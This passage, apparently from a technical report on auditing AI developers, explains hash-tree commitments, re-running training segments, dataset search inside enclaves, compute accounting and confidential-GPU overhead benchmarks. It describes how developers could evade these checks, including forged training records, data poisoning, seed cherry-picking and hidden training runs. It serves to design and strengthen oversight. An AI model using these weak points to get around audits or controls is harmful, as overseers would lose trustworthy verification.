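### Committing first, choosing afterward

The developer must not be able to rewrite its records once it knows which ones the verifier will check, so it starts by publishing a commitment to all of them. A single hash of the whole archive would work, but anyone checking one record would then have to process everything. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids this by hashing the records separately and combining the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. For four records:

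root = H( H( H(*a*) ‖ H(*b*) ) ‖ H( H(*c*) ‖ H(*d*) ) )

To show that *c* belongs to the archive, the developer supplies *c*, H(*d*) and the combined hash of *a* and *b*. The enclave recalculates the root from these, and the result doesn't match the original root if anyone has altered *c*. Doubling the archive adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for an archive of a million records needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

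The verifier chooses what to check only after the commitment. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) bases the choice on something that doesn't exist until then, such as the hash of the next block on a public blockchain, so that the developer cannot predict it.

The record of a logged answer contains the prompt, the answer, the settings, the seed (a number from which the software generated its random choices) and the hash of the weights. The enclave confirms that the record and the weights match their commitments, runs the model on the prompt again and reports only "match" or "mismatch". Three hundred checks release 300 bits, far too few to leak the weights.

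The developer divides the training run into segments, each a series of updates between two checkpoints. A checkpoint includes the weights and the optimizer state, which consists of running averages the training algorithm uses to size its next update. The enclave loads the first checkpoint, runs the committed code on the listed data in the listed order, and compares the result with the second checkpoint. Each segment starts where the previous one ended, so the segments form a chain from the starting weights to the finished model. The weights in the last checkpoint should have the same hash as the weights the developer serves.

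The start of the chain also needs a check, because a developer could otherwise train a model in secret and present the resulting weights as random starting weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a protocol in which the developer commits in advance to the seed that determines both the starting weights and the order of the data.

### Early schemes and the attacks on them

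*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed hashing the training data and re-checking selected transitions between checkpoints. In 2021, Jia and colleagues developed a similar method, called proof-of-learning, to settle disputes over who had trained a model. Other researchers then found ways to forge records that passed the checks, using less computation than honest training.

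*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted the idea to laws and treaties on large training runs. A government would need to catch a developer willing to spend heavily on cheating, so Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal than proof-of-learning, which only had to defeat forgers who spent less than the original run cost. They also added a test that takes little computation and doesn't require re-running any training. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just been trained on, so the verifier can check whether this improvement appears at the right checkpoint. Their checks added as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run.

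Newer work has found weaknesses in this memorization test. Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that a model can memorize all the declared text and still have trained on undeclared data. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that got past the test in at least one setting. Choi and colleagues also assumed that the verifier could see the weights and data and would keep them secure. They left confidentiality to future work, and an enclave could provide it.

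### How many segments to re-run

Suppose a share *f* of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs *k* of them, chosen at random. Each choice misses the false segments with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of finding at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 re-runs have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on fabricated training records for networks with only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, and their detection rates roughly matched it. Re-running was essential because none of their statistical tests could tell a fabricated record from an honest one if the forger had copied genuine statistics into it.

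A single false segment is much harder to find. The table assumes a run of 10,000 segments and a verifier that never picks the same one twice.

| False segments | Chance that 300 re-runs find one | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | About 30 |
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

A developer that skips a quarter of the training to save money has to falsify a quarter of the record, and re-running a few dozen segments would almost certainly expose it. Adding forbidden data requires falsifying much less of the record. If a run of 10 trillion tokens is divided into 10,000 segments, each segment covers a billion tokens. Three thousand virology papers of 10,000 tokens each total 30 million tokens, so they would fit into one segment. Liu and Sharma cite work by Souly and colleagues showing that the number of samples needed to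 poison a model stays nearly constant as training runs grow, so the share of false segments can shrink.

Shorter segments reduce the computation needed for each re-run without changing the share of the work that is false, but the developer has to store more checkpoints. Nguyen and colleagues draw the sample after each pass through the data, so that the developer can delete everything else. In their tests, this cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. Su and colleagues kept evidence only every 2,000 steps, which cut storage almost 2,000-fold but made each re-run longer.

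### Why an honest re-run may not match

Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back down each time, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A GPU adds many numbers in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests it is processing together. In mixture-of-experts models, other customers' requests can also affect which experts process a token.

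These tiny differences sometimes change a word, which may change everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with random choices switched off, and gave 80 different answers. Special software can keep the order of the sums constant and produce identical results on identical hardware. But an enclave may have to check work done on a different chip, and it must then allow for small differences.

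Karvonen and colleagues make the tolerance for logged answers quite narrow by using the seed. Most serving software adds a random number to each possible token's score and picks the highest total. A verifier with the seed can regenerate the same random numbers. It feeds the whole logged answer through the model in one pass, which is faster than writing the answer again, and calculates at each position

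δ = (highest total) − (total of the logged token)

If the logged token had the highest total, δ is zero. Rounding produces a few small nonzero values, while a different model produces more and larger ones. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with results from honest runs. In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly when both sides followed the same specification.

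The method detected a model quantized to 4 bits within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as compressing the model's working memory of the conversation, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The main version of the test could not reliably detect an increase in the randomness setting from 1.0 to 1.1 in a 30-billion-parameter model when the honest comparison runs came from different types of GPU. Honest runs from one widely used program for running models differed from the reference about as much as the compressed version did, and Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main comparison. Someone therefore has to decide which differences are acceptable before the verifier can call a result a mismatch.

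Karvonen and colleagues say that their method can't verify closed models because the verifier needs the weights. Running the verifier inside an enclave would remove that obstacle. However, the developer should not be free to choose the seed, because it could generate answers with many seeds and log the most harmless answer, and the record would still match when re-run. Calculating the seed from the prompt and a running counter would prevent this.

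Training needs a tolerance too. Choi and colleagues use a measure from earlier work that compares the error with the distance the weights moved. If *W*₀ is the first checkpoint, *W*₁ the developer's second checkpoint and *Ŵ*₁ the verifier's version of it, then

error = ‖*Ŵ*₁ − *W*₁‖ / ½( ‖*Ŵ*₁ − *W*₀‖ + ‖*W*₁ − *W*₀‖ )

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers. A single total like this can hide a large change to a few weights. Su and colleagues instead compare the gradients and look at the whole distribution of differences. They set the limits by repeating honest training on ten GPUs. They then gave an attacker full knowledge of those limits and had it push the model toward chosen wrong answers while staying inside them. The attack never succeeded against their system, but it beat each of three older schemes at least once. The result does not cover attacks on the optimizer state, which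 Su and colleagues leave out of scope.

A tight tolerance also causes false alarms. If an honest segment fails the check 0.5% of the time, an honest developer has a 78% chance (1 − 0.995^300) of failing at least once in 300 re-runs. The verifier should therefore repeat the segment after a first mismatch, preferably on the type of chip that the developer used.

### Checking work done outside the enclave

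Re-running even a short segment of a large model's training may need more memory than an enclave has. The optimizer state alone can take twice as much memory as the weights. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem with AFTUNE, which checks fine-tuning and inference a few layers at a time.

AFTUNE addresses the case where a company pays a cloud provider to fine-tune a secret model on the company's own data. The provider trains on ordinary GPUs at close to full speed. AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a group of layers for a group of training steps, such as four layers for eight steps. For each block, the provider records the activations and gradients that cross its layer boundaries, along with the weights and optimizer state at its start and end. The provider then sends the company hashes of these records.

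To check a block, the enclave loads the recorded inputs, confirms their hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results with the recorded outputs. Each block's output is the next block's input, so a provider that falsifies one block must also falsify its neighbors or leave a mismatch. The chain ends at the published hash of the original model and the customer's own data, neither of which the provider can change later. An auditor would get less assurance than the customer does, because the developer being audited also supplies the data.

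Jin and colleagues tested the system on models of up to 14 billion parameters, with an enclave on an ordinary processor that had only 16 GB of memory. Recording increased training time for the largest model, Qwen3-14B, by 11 to 28%, and the enclave took between 30 seconds and two minutes to check a block. Checking part of a logged answer took 18 to 27 seconds. Storage would be the bigger problem for a frontier developer. The records for 2,048 training samples took up at least 179 GB, and at that rate a million samples would need about 87 TB.

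The chance of detection varies widely, as the sampling formula suggests. Jin and colleagues calculate that re-running 5% of the blocks would have an 87% chance of exposing a provider that skipped a quarter of the steps. If the provider altered a tenth of the weights at a single step, re-running half the blocks would catch it only half the time.

For poisoned data, they recommend checking only the blocks that take in the training text. In their example, a tenth of the samples are poisoned, and using a budget of 10% of all blocks this way raises detection to 98%. That run has only 16 such blocks, though, and the budget covers about 13 of them. Concentrating on the inputs is sound advice, but the same budget would be less likely to catch poison confined to one block of a long run.

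They also advise customers to wait until training has finished before choosing any blocks, because a provider that can watch the early checks may notice which parts the customer favors and cheat elsewhere.

The tolerance for rounding errors could let a developer alter logged answers undetected. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, rounding errors were sometimes as large as the smallest deliberate changes that could alter an answer. Jin and colleagues therefore consider 32-bit numbers the minimum for checking inference. This would be expensive for many commercial services, which run at 16 or even 8 bits to save memory and time. They argue that a provider would rarely have time to calculate an answer-altering change while a customer waits, but they don't count this as a guarantee. The time limit would offer little protection in an audit of old logs if the developer could prepare the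 answers before committing to them.

For training, the changes that planted a hidden behavior were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors, even at 16 bits. However, this experiment measured one change made all at once, and a patient attacker could try to make a small change in each of thousands of blocks. Su and colleagues tested something closer to that case by attacking the gradients within the permitted limits. They failed to break their own system, which is somewhat reassuring.

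### Searching a sealed dataset

A matching segment is evidence that the developer trained on the committed data, but it doesn't show whether that data includes, for example, virology papers. An enclave can also search the dataset directly. The developer loads its sealed data, the auditor loads a list of items to look for, and a program that both have approved counts the matches. The list can stay secret too, so an evaluator could check whether its private test questions had leaked into the training data, or a publisher could check for its books, without giving the developer another copy of the text.

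The result would be a certificate such as

Sign( *m* ‖ root ‖ H(list) ‖ number of matches )

where *m* is the measurement of the search program and the root is that of the dataset's hash tree. The root has to match the one in the training record, or the developer could submit a cleaned copy for the search and train on the original.

Exact searches take little compute. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens, at four bytes each, takes up 60 TB, which a machine reading one gigabyte per second can scan in about 17 hours. But exact searches miss paraphrases, translations and summaries. A model that recognizes virology text would catch more of these but need more compute per document, so an auditor might want to run it on a sample. Sampling works badly for rare items. If 3,000 of 10 billion documents are virology papers, a random sample of a million has only a 26% chance of including at least one. A better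 plan is to run a crude filter over everything and use the model on the documents the filter selects.

Each answer also reveals something about the data, and an auditor who could submit unlimited lists could work out the developer's sources title by title. The two sides should therefore agree beforehand on the number and type of searches.

Liu and Sharma have built something close to this, but without an enclave. Their system records a fingerprint of the data and weights at every update, repeats 1% of the updates, and produces a certificate that can be used to check whether a given piece of text was in the training data. In tests with models of up to two billion parameters, it almost always detected added, removed or substituted data in the amounts that earlier research found were enough to poison a model. For speed, the working version relies on a scrambled program, and on what Liu and Sharma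 call an engineering assumption that the trainer cannot copy or alter it. An attested enclave would be a firmer basis for the same design.

Other certificates cover general properties of the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes one that shows every training example came from an approved set and no source exceeded its quota, without revealing the examples. It uses zero-knowledge proofs. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), these proofs can also certify individual training steps or a finished model's performance on inputs an auditor chooses. An enclave could run the same checks as ordinary computation and sign the results, but the auditor would have to trust the chip.

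### Runs that nobody declared

If every re-run matches and the search finds no virology papers, the declared data probably produced the deployed model. But the company could have trained a second model on the papers, left it out of the records, and used it to write new training text for the declared model. All the hashes would still match, and an exact search for the papers would find nothing. The company could also have trained several models and declared only the one whose training history looked best.

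To rule this out, the regulator needs evidence about chips as well as files. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data center operator lists everything its chips did, the verifier checks the list, partly by re-running samples of the work, and the operator then shows that too little chip time remains for a forbidden run.

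For example, 10,000 GPUs provide 7.2 million GPU-hours in 30 days. If verified jobs account for 6.8 million, 400,000 GPU-hours are unexplained. A forbidden run that needed a million GPU-hours could not have taken place there that month, but it could have been spread over three months or several data centers. The re-runs would have to measure time as well as results, because a developer could hide a secret job by overstating how long the declared ones took. Accounting can rule out a large undeclared run but not a small one, such as 500 GPU-hours of fine-tuning to give an existing model extra training in virology, which would fit within the unexplained hours.

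Shavit's proposal includes a more direct check for undeclared runs. Each chip's built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. Inspectors would examine chips at random and ask the developer for the training record behind each snapshot, and a snapshot without one would point to an undeclared run. By the same sampling formula, inspecting 300 chips would have a 95% chance of finding a secret run that used 1% of the chips and left a snapshot on each of them.

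Both methods fail if the developer has chips that nobody knows about. Shavit would track chips from the factory onward, but noted in 2023 that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands, many without the necessary security features. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips in each data center and install cameras to check that none leave. They warn that developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small ones.

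Little of this technology is ready. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers chip registries achievable in the near term but says proof of training and on-chip metering still need research. Ansari cites one estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes letting chips combine their records into a single statement, for example that nobody had used a given set of devices to train a model above a certain size, though the statement would cover only the devices in that set.

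Regulators mostly rely on what developers tell them. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but Ansari finds no independent technical check on the figures companies report. Cloud providers already record chip-hours to bill their customers. The regulator in the virology case could compare those bills with the declared runs. This would expose a large omission on rented machines but would not cover chips the company owns.

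## Where the lost speed goes

The virology test, the lie-detection probes and the re-runs of old training would all take longer in confidential-computing mode. Published figures for the slowdown range from no loss to more than half of a GPU's throughput. The GPU's arithmetic hardly slows down, so most of this variation comes from how often a workload moves data into or out of the GPU and how well the software handles those transfers.

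*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) compares the same calculations on an Nvidia B300 with the mode on and off. (The B200 and B300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the Hopper generation of the H100 and H200.) With the mode on, the GPU multiplied large tables of numbers, which is most of the work in a language model, at 99.8% of normal speed. A chain of 96,000 such multiplications, run without contacting the processor, took 7.04 seconds instead of 7.03.

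The weights stay in the GPU's memory during the calculation. According to Yin and Wang, a firewall rather than encryption protects this memory, so the GPU has nothing to decrypt as it works. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), however, lists memory encryption among Blackwell's new features. A memory test on the B300 lost 9% of its speed. Yin and Wang don't explain this loss, but the near-perfect result for long calculations suggests that it rarely matters in practice.

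### Copying data to the GPU

A GPU normally copies data directly from the processor's memory. In confidential-computing mode, it can't read the enclave's private memory, so all data passes in encrypted form through a bounce buffer in memory that the host can read.

This detour cut the bandwidth of ordinary transfers on the B300 from 55 to 11 GB per second, and Yin and Wang found nearly the same drop on an H200. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Khan, Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a drop from 52 to 3.5 GB per second on a B200.

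Encryption explains only part of the drop. When Yin and Wang switched off the processor's built-in encryption instructions, two-way bandwidth on the protected machine fell from 40 to 5.5 GB per second, so encryption speed can matter. But switching off only the fastest of those instructions reduced bandwidth by just 3.4%. Queuing was the tighter limit, because all the copies made by one program had to wait for a few secure channels. Several programs copying at once recovered 62 to 70% of normal bandwidth.

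Programmers usually speed up transfers by "pinning" data, which fixes it in one place in memory so that the GPU can fetch it directly. But Verma and Drean found that pinned transfers on the B300 kept only about 20% of their speed, while ordinary ones kept 78% and ended up faster.

For an audit, this mostly affects loading the model. vLLM's standard loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, an open model whose files total 59 gigabytes, onto a confidential B300. Yin and Wang's loader, which opens eight secure sessions beforehand and uses them in parallel, took 8.4 seconds. In their abstract, they call this a "34x model-load slowdown", but both runs were confidential, so the figure measures the gain from a better loader, not the slowdown caused by the enclave. They don't report a load time for an unprotected machine.

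Once the weights are loaded, only a few kilobytes per token cross the link, unless the server saves space by moving a conversation's working memory out to the processor and later bringing it back. In one test of this, the wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds.

### Twelve microseconds per command

The processor also has to send commands to the GPU. A language model reads the whole prompt in one large calculation, then writes its answer one token at a time. In each round of writing, called a decoding step, a server usually adds one token to many answers at once. A step can require hundreds of commands, and in confidential-computing mode each command also passes through the encrypted link.

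Khan and colleagues found that this adds about 12 microseconds per command on a B200. Encryption used only 0.5% of the processor's time in their decoding test because the commands are short. Verma and Drean likewise traced most of the delay to the setup before encryption. They found that it roughly doubled on Blackwell when a machine switched from single-GPU to multi-GPU mode, but could not explain why.

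Twelve microseconds sounds negligible, but a test with Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, shows how it adds up. It ran in vLLM on a single B200, which wrote eight answers at a time and needed about 185 commands for each step:

185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms

The unprotected step took 4.51 milliseconds, so the protected one should take about 6.7 milliseconds. Khan and colleagues measured 6.79 milliseconds, within about 1% of that prediction. Since each step produces eight tokens, throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second, a loss of 33%.

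In general, if *t* is the length of an unprotected step, *n* the number of commands and *c* the time added to each, then

throughput lost = *nc* / (*t* + *nc*)

The loss falls as *t* grows. A server that generates more answers at once has longer steps but sends about the same number of commands. If the unprotected step took 15 milliseconds, the same delay would reduce throughput by only 13%. The loss is also smaller for larger models. On a single H200, Verma and Drean measured a loss of 8% for a model with eight billion parameters and 1% for one with 70 billion.

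Faster GPUs lose a larger percentage of their speed because they shorten *t* but not the delay. Yin and Wang found that the same software lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell card, and about 26% on a B300. Auditors should therefore be wary of applying an old figure to a new chip.

The most effective remedy is to send fewer commands by replaying recorded sequences, a feature called CUDA graphs. In a synthetic test where one recording covered the whole step, confidential-computing mode added only 4% to the time. vLLM can't record the whole step because it breaks the recording at every attention layer (where the model relates each token to earlier ones), which is why 185 commands remained.

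With recording switched off completely, Qwen3.5-9B produced 246 tokens per second unprotected and 127 protected, a loss of 48%. Pour Demain's interpretability test on GLM-5.1 had to run with recording off.

### Waiting for a token that has already been written

After each step, the CPU copies the newly generated tokens from the GPU. This copy is tiny, and serving software normally prepares the next step during it, a technique called asynchronous copying. In confidential-computing mode, the program must wait for the copy to finish before preparing the next step, which leaves the GPU idle until that step is ready.

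Khan and colleagues measured this with Qwen3-8B on a B200, using the standard version of SGLang, another widely used program for running models. Throughput fell by 34 to 39%. At the heaviest load, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, and its power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts. An auditor who sees a protected GPU drawing much less power than usual can suspect idle time, since extra work on the GPU would not lower its power draw.

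The patch hands the waiting to a worker thread, which runs alongside the program's main thread. The copy still takes as long, but the main thread can meanwhile prepare the next step. With this patch, a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, lost less than 1% of its speed at every load the team tried. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

The patch seems to remove most of the loss, though comparing 39% with 1% overstates its effect, because the second model was nine times larger and would have lost less anyway. But Khan and colleagues also report a single-GPU run in which the patch cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the unprotected machine.

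Yin and Wang found the same problem in vLLM, though less directly. In a profile of Qwen3.6-27B on a B300, nearly all the lost time appeared in 1,138 small copies to the GPU, whose average time had risen from 32 to 1,389 microseconds. They wrote patches that reused memory or combined copies, but none helped much. The copies had probably spent most of that time waiting for other transfers, a cause the profile didn't show.

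Turning off the overlap between copying and preparation with a single vLLM setting reduced the speed loss from 21% to 9%. This setting slows an unprotected server, but a protected one had stopped benefiting from the overlap and still incurred its overhead.

They also tried a worker thread, which closed about half the gap at the heaviest load. It raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, against 6,020 without protection. They say that it closes up to 92% of the gap, but 92% is the patched server's speed as a share of normal speed.

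Confidential-computing mode can also slow AI software by disabling some of the GPU's timers. This is a deliberate security measure, because precise timings can leak information about the work. AI software uses those timers to compare several versions of a calculation and pick the fastest, so without them it may pick a slow one. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a fix that uses a different clock on the GPU.

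When Khan and colleagues published in August 2026, the worker-thread patch was not yet standard in the main serving programs. An audit team that installs one of these programs without the patch could easily lose a third of its throughput and mistakenly blame the hardware.

### Messages between GPUs

A model too large for one GPU has to be divided among several. The usual method, tensor parallelism, splits every layer across the GPUs, which then have to combine their partial results twice per layer. They do this over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs in a server. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic, but Hopper GPUs send it unencrypted and rely on the whole group being assigned to one user.

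On four B200 GPUs, Khan and colleagues found that encryption reduced bandwidth by 10 to 18%, depending on the type of transfer. Their table lists a 10% loss for the operation that combines partial results, but the speeds beside it, 185 and 156 GB per second, work out to a 16% loss. The delay on a very short message rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

If exchanges take up a share *s* of each step and bandwidth falls by a share *b*, the step grows by

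*s* × *b* / (1 − *b*)

With *s* at 20% and *b* at 15%, that is 3.5%. Serving more people at once dilutes the overhead from commands but not this overhead, because each extra answer adds data to exchange. Software can reduce it only by exchanging less data.

Blackwell also loses some speed because the switch that connects the GPUs can't add up encrypted data. In an unprotected server, the switch can add up the GPUs' partial results as they pass through, but with encryption the GPUs have to do the adding themselves. This may also change the order of the additions, and hence the rounding, so a re-run in an enclave might not exactly match a record made outside one.

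Verma and Drean measured a further delay of 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange. They attribute it to Nvidia's closed firmware and expect it to be hard to avoid in software. Encryption isn't the cause, because Hopper had almost the same delay without encryption. In a 60-layer model, 120 exchanges per token would add at least 1.2 milliseconds.

Khan and colleagues got more encouraging results with MiniMax-M2.7, an open model with 229 billion parameters, running on eight B200s. With one request at a time, each token took about 5.8 milliseconds. They found no slowdown, though an extra 1.2 milliseconds would have been obvious. Their software used recorded commands and a custom routine for combining results, and together these probably avoid most of the delay.

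At a more typical load of 32 simultaneous requests, with 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers, the loss was 2.8 to 3.6% across repeated runs. On four GPUs the loss was 1.5%, because fewer GPUs took part in each exchange. Four GPUs also delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so two copies of the model on four GPUs each would produce nearly twice as many tokens as one copy on eight. For this model, the way it is split across GPUs affects throughput far more than running it confidentially does.

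Untuned software loses much more speed than tuned software when a model is split across many GPUs. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6 in ordinary vLLM on B300s. With a single request, throughput was 59% of normal on four GPUs and 46% on eight.

Some models can run without tensor parallelism in their attention layers, with each GPU handling different requests and holding different experts. Khan and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-397B this way, and the speed loss fell from 11% with 4,000-token prompts to 2% with 32,000-token ones. When they split MiniMax-M2.7's attention layers across pairs of GPUs, the loss rose from 9% to 14.5% over the same range. Both tests used short answers and switched off some of the tuning, so the trends are more useful than the exact figures.

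### The studies on one scale

The earliest widely cited figures come from *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which reported a speed loss below 7% for most requests and close to zero for a model with 70 billion parameters. The large model ran on one H100 at about 2.5 tokens per second, or 400 milliseconds per token, so a delay of a few milliseconds would hardly show.

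*Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, reports a similar result. With a 32-billion-parameter model and prompts of about 8,000 tokens, running an H100 in confidential mode added just under 1% to the response time. These conditions were favorable because reading a long prompt is mostly arithmetic.

Later studies used faster software or heavier loads. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports throughput gaps of 11.5 to 20.2%, calculated as a share of the confidential speed. Dividing by the normal speed, as the other studies mostly do, gives 10.3 to 16.8%. The larger model tested also reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when protected. The paper includes no profiling and doesn't name the serving software, so it is hard to tell how much of the lost speed a patch would recover.

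*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger throughput overhead of 35 to 63% for a small model with short prompts on an H200. But the time per token rose by only 35 to 74%, which implies a throughput loss of about 26 to 43%. Schambach and colleagues probably also divided the lost speed by the confidential speed. The loss is still several times what Zhu and colleagues found for the same model, most likely because the newer setup was better optimized and so had shorter steps.

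The table gives every result as the share of normal throughput lost.

| Model | GPUs | Software | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One H100 or H200 | vLLM, 2024 version | 3–9% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B, Qwen3-30B | One H100 | Not named | 10.3–16.8% | Wang and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | One H200 | TensorRT-LLM | About 26–43% | Schambach and colleagues |
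| Qwen3-8B | One B200 | SGLang, unpatched | 34–39% | Khan and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-72B | One B200 | SGLang, patched | Under 1% | Khan and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One B300 | vLLM, default settings | 21% | Yin and Wang |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One B300 | vLLM, overlap off | 9% | Yin and Wang |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | Four B200s | SGLang, patched | 1.5% | Khan and colleagues |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | Eight B200s | SGLang, patched | 2.8–3.6% | Khan and colleagues |
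| Qwen3.5-397B | Eight B300s | SGLang, patched | 1.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| Kimi K2.6 | Eight B300s | vLLM, unpatched | 30–57% | Verma and Drean |
| Training, models of 41B and 43B | Eight B200s | Megatron-core | 10–12% | Khan and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning, models of 31B and 70B | Eight H200s or B300s | NeMo AutoModel | 18–32% | Verma and Drean |

Most of these researchers have a commercial interest in the technology. Khan and colleagues work for Confidential.ai, Yin and Wang for Phala, and Verma and Drean for Tinfoil, all confidential-computing companies. Several of the 2024 study's researchers were also at Phala. The *EnclaveX* team includes staff from a cloud company and from Scontain, which makes the software they tested. NVIDIA makes the GPUs. Wang and colleagues work for Mozilla and its advertising company Anonym, and Hazy Research is a university group.

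Sellers have a reason to report small slowdowns. A seller that also offers tuned software benefits if other software shows a large slowdown, so the contrast between patched and unpatched results deserves some caution too. NVIDIA's headline figure is 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 settings in its table reach that, and the worst loses 7.5%. NVIDIA also ran its unprotected tests without an option that can speed up exchanges between GPUs, so the loss against a fully tuned machine might be larger.

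Still, two groups with competing interests got similar results for patched software on eight GPUs, using two different large models. A single-digit percentage loss in speed looks realistic for a skilled team. Many of the figures come from single runs, and Khan and colleagues estimate the noise in theirs at about two percentage points, so small differences between rows mean little.

### Training and fine-tuning

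Training does arithmetic in larger chunks than inference, but GPUs that train a model together exchange far more data. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average with TEE protection as without it, and over 41 times as long for one model. The GPUs split each exchange into many small messages and encrypted each one. Combining them into larger messages cut the average to about three times the unprotected time.

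Blackwell's encrypted links have greatly reduced this overhead. Khan and colleagues trained a 41-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers on eight B200s, and each step grew from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, a 12% loss of throughput. A mixture-of-experts model of about the same size lost 10%. The researchers attribute the whole loss to messages between GPUs.

The first model lost 19% of its speed with 8-bit numbers, so Khan and colleagues recommend 16-bit training in enclaves. But their 8-bit run was also slower than the 16-bit one on the unprotected machine, which defeats the usual purpose of using 8 bits. A better-tuned 8-bit run might give a different result.

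Verma and Drean found larger losses in fine-tuning. Training lost 18 to 21% of its speed when it updated all the weights, and 30 to 32% with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA does less arithmetic per step but needs nearly as many commands, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of the time.

These losses wouldn't stop a regulator from checking a training run. Re-running 300 of 10,000 segments repeats 3% of the original computation. A 12% loss of throughput raises that to 3.4%, and a 21% loss to 3.8%. To test whether 500 GPU-hours of LoRA training brought back dangerous knowledge, an auditor would need about 740 GPU-hours in an enclave.

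### What an audit would pay

A test with short answers loses more speed than one with long answers. Khan and colleagues varied the answer length for MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s, keeping prompts at 1,024 tokens and the load at 32 requests. The loss was 14.4% for 256-token answers, 10.1% for 512, 7.0% for 1,024 and 1.1% for 2,048. They explain that the GPUs exchange their largest messages while processing the prompt, and a long answer spreads that delay over more tokens.

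The explanation may be incomplete, because a 32,768-token prompt with a 2,048-token answer showed no measurable loss. The 1.1% loss is also low, since the same setting lost about 3% in the repeated runs mentioned earlier.

To find the GPU-hours needed in an enclave, an auditor can divide the normal number by the share of throughput that remains. For a job that would take 1,000 GPU-hours unprotected:

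- a benchmark with 256-token answers needs 1,000 / 0.856 ≈ 1,168 hours, or 168 extra,
- a long agent task with 2,048-token answers needs 1,000 / 0.989 ≈ 1,011 hours, or 11 extra. At a 3% loss it would need about 31 extra.

A multiple-choice test, where the model may write only a letter, could have a larger overhead than the first example, and so could some agent tasks. An agent that writes a long program resembles the second example, but one that issues brief commands and reads each result before continuing may behave more like a series of short answers. If such an agent runs alone on unpatched software, the overhead could be far larger. In Verma and Drean's test with one short request at a time, Kimi K2.6 kept only 52% of its throughput, which would turn 1,000 GPU-hours into about 1,900.

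Two common speedups also need checking. One is speculative decoding, in which the software guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together. This requires extra communication with the processor, and on a single Blackwell GPU it raised the overhead in time per token from about 21–26% to 70%. The other is moving an agent's working memory to the processor while the agent waits for a tool. When Yin and Wang tested this, turning off vLLM's overlap setting cut the wait for the first token from 935 to 413 milliseconds, almost the normal figure.

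The lost speed doesn't matter much for a small audit. MiniMax-M2.7 would take about 118 seconds to generate the virology test's 300 answers of 1,000 tokens each on an unprotected server, and about 126 seconds in an enclave. In OpenMined's rehearsal, agreeing on and approving the code took 27 minutes. Speed becomes a serious concern only for large agent evaluations, for retraining, or if the company also has to serve the public from enclaves.

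### Startup, attestation and more than one server

Nearly all these benchmarks start timing after the model has loaded. None measures a complete startup, from booting the virtual machine and checking its attestation report to decrypting the sealed weights and producing the first token. Yin and Wang report two parts of this, the loading times and the 10 to 20 seconds needed to assign a group of B300s to a user. Startup time hardly matters for an audit that runs for hours, but it would matter in the protocol of Schnabl and colleagues, which starts a new enclave for every user session.

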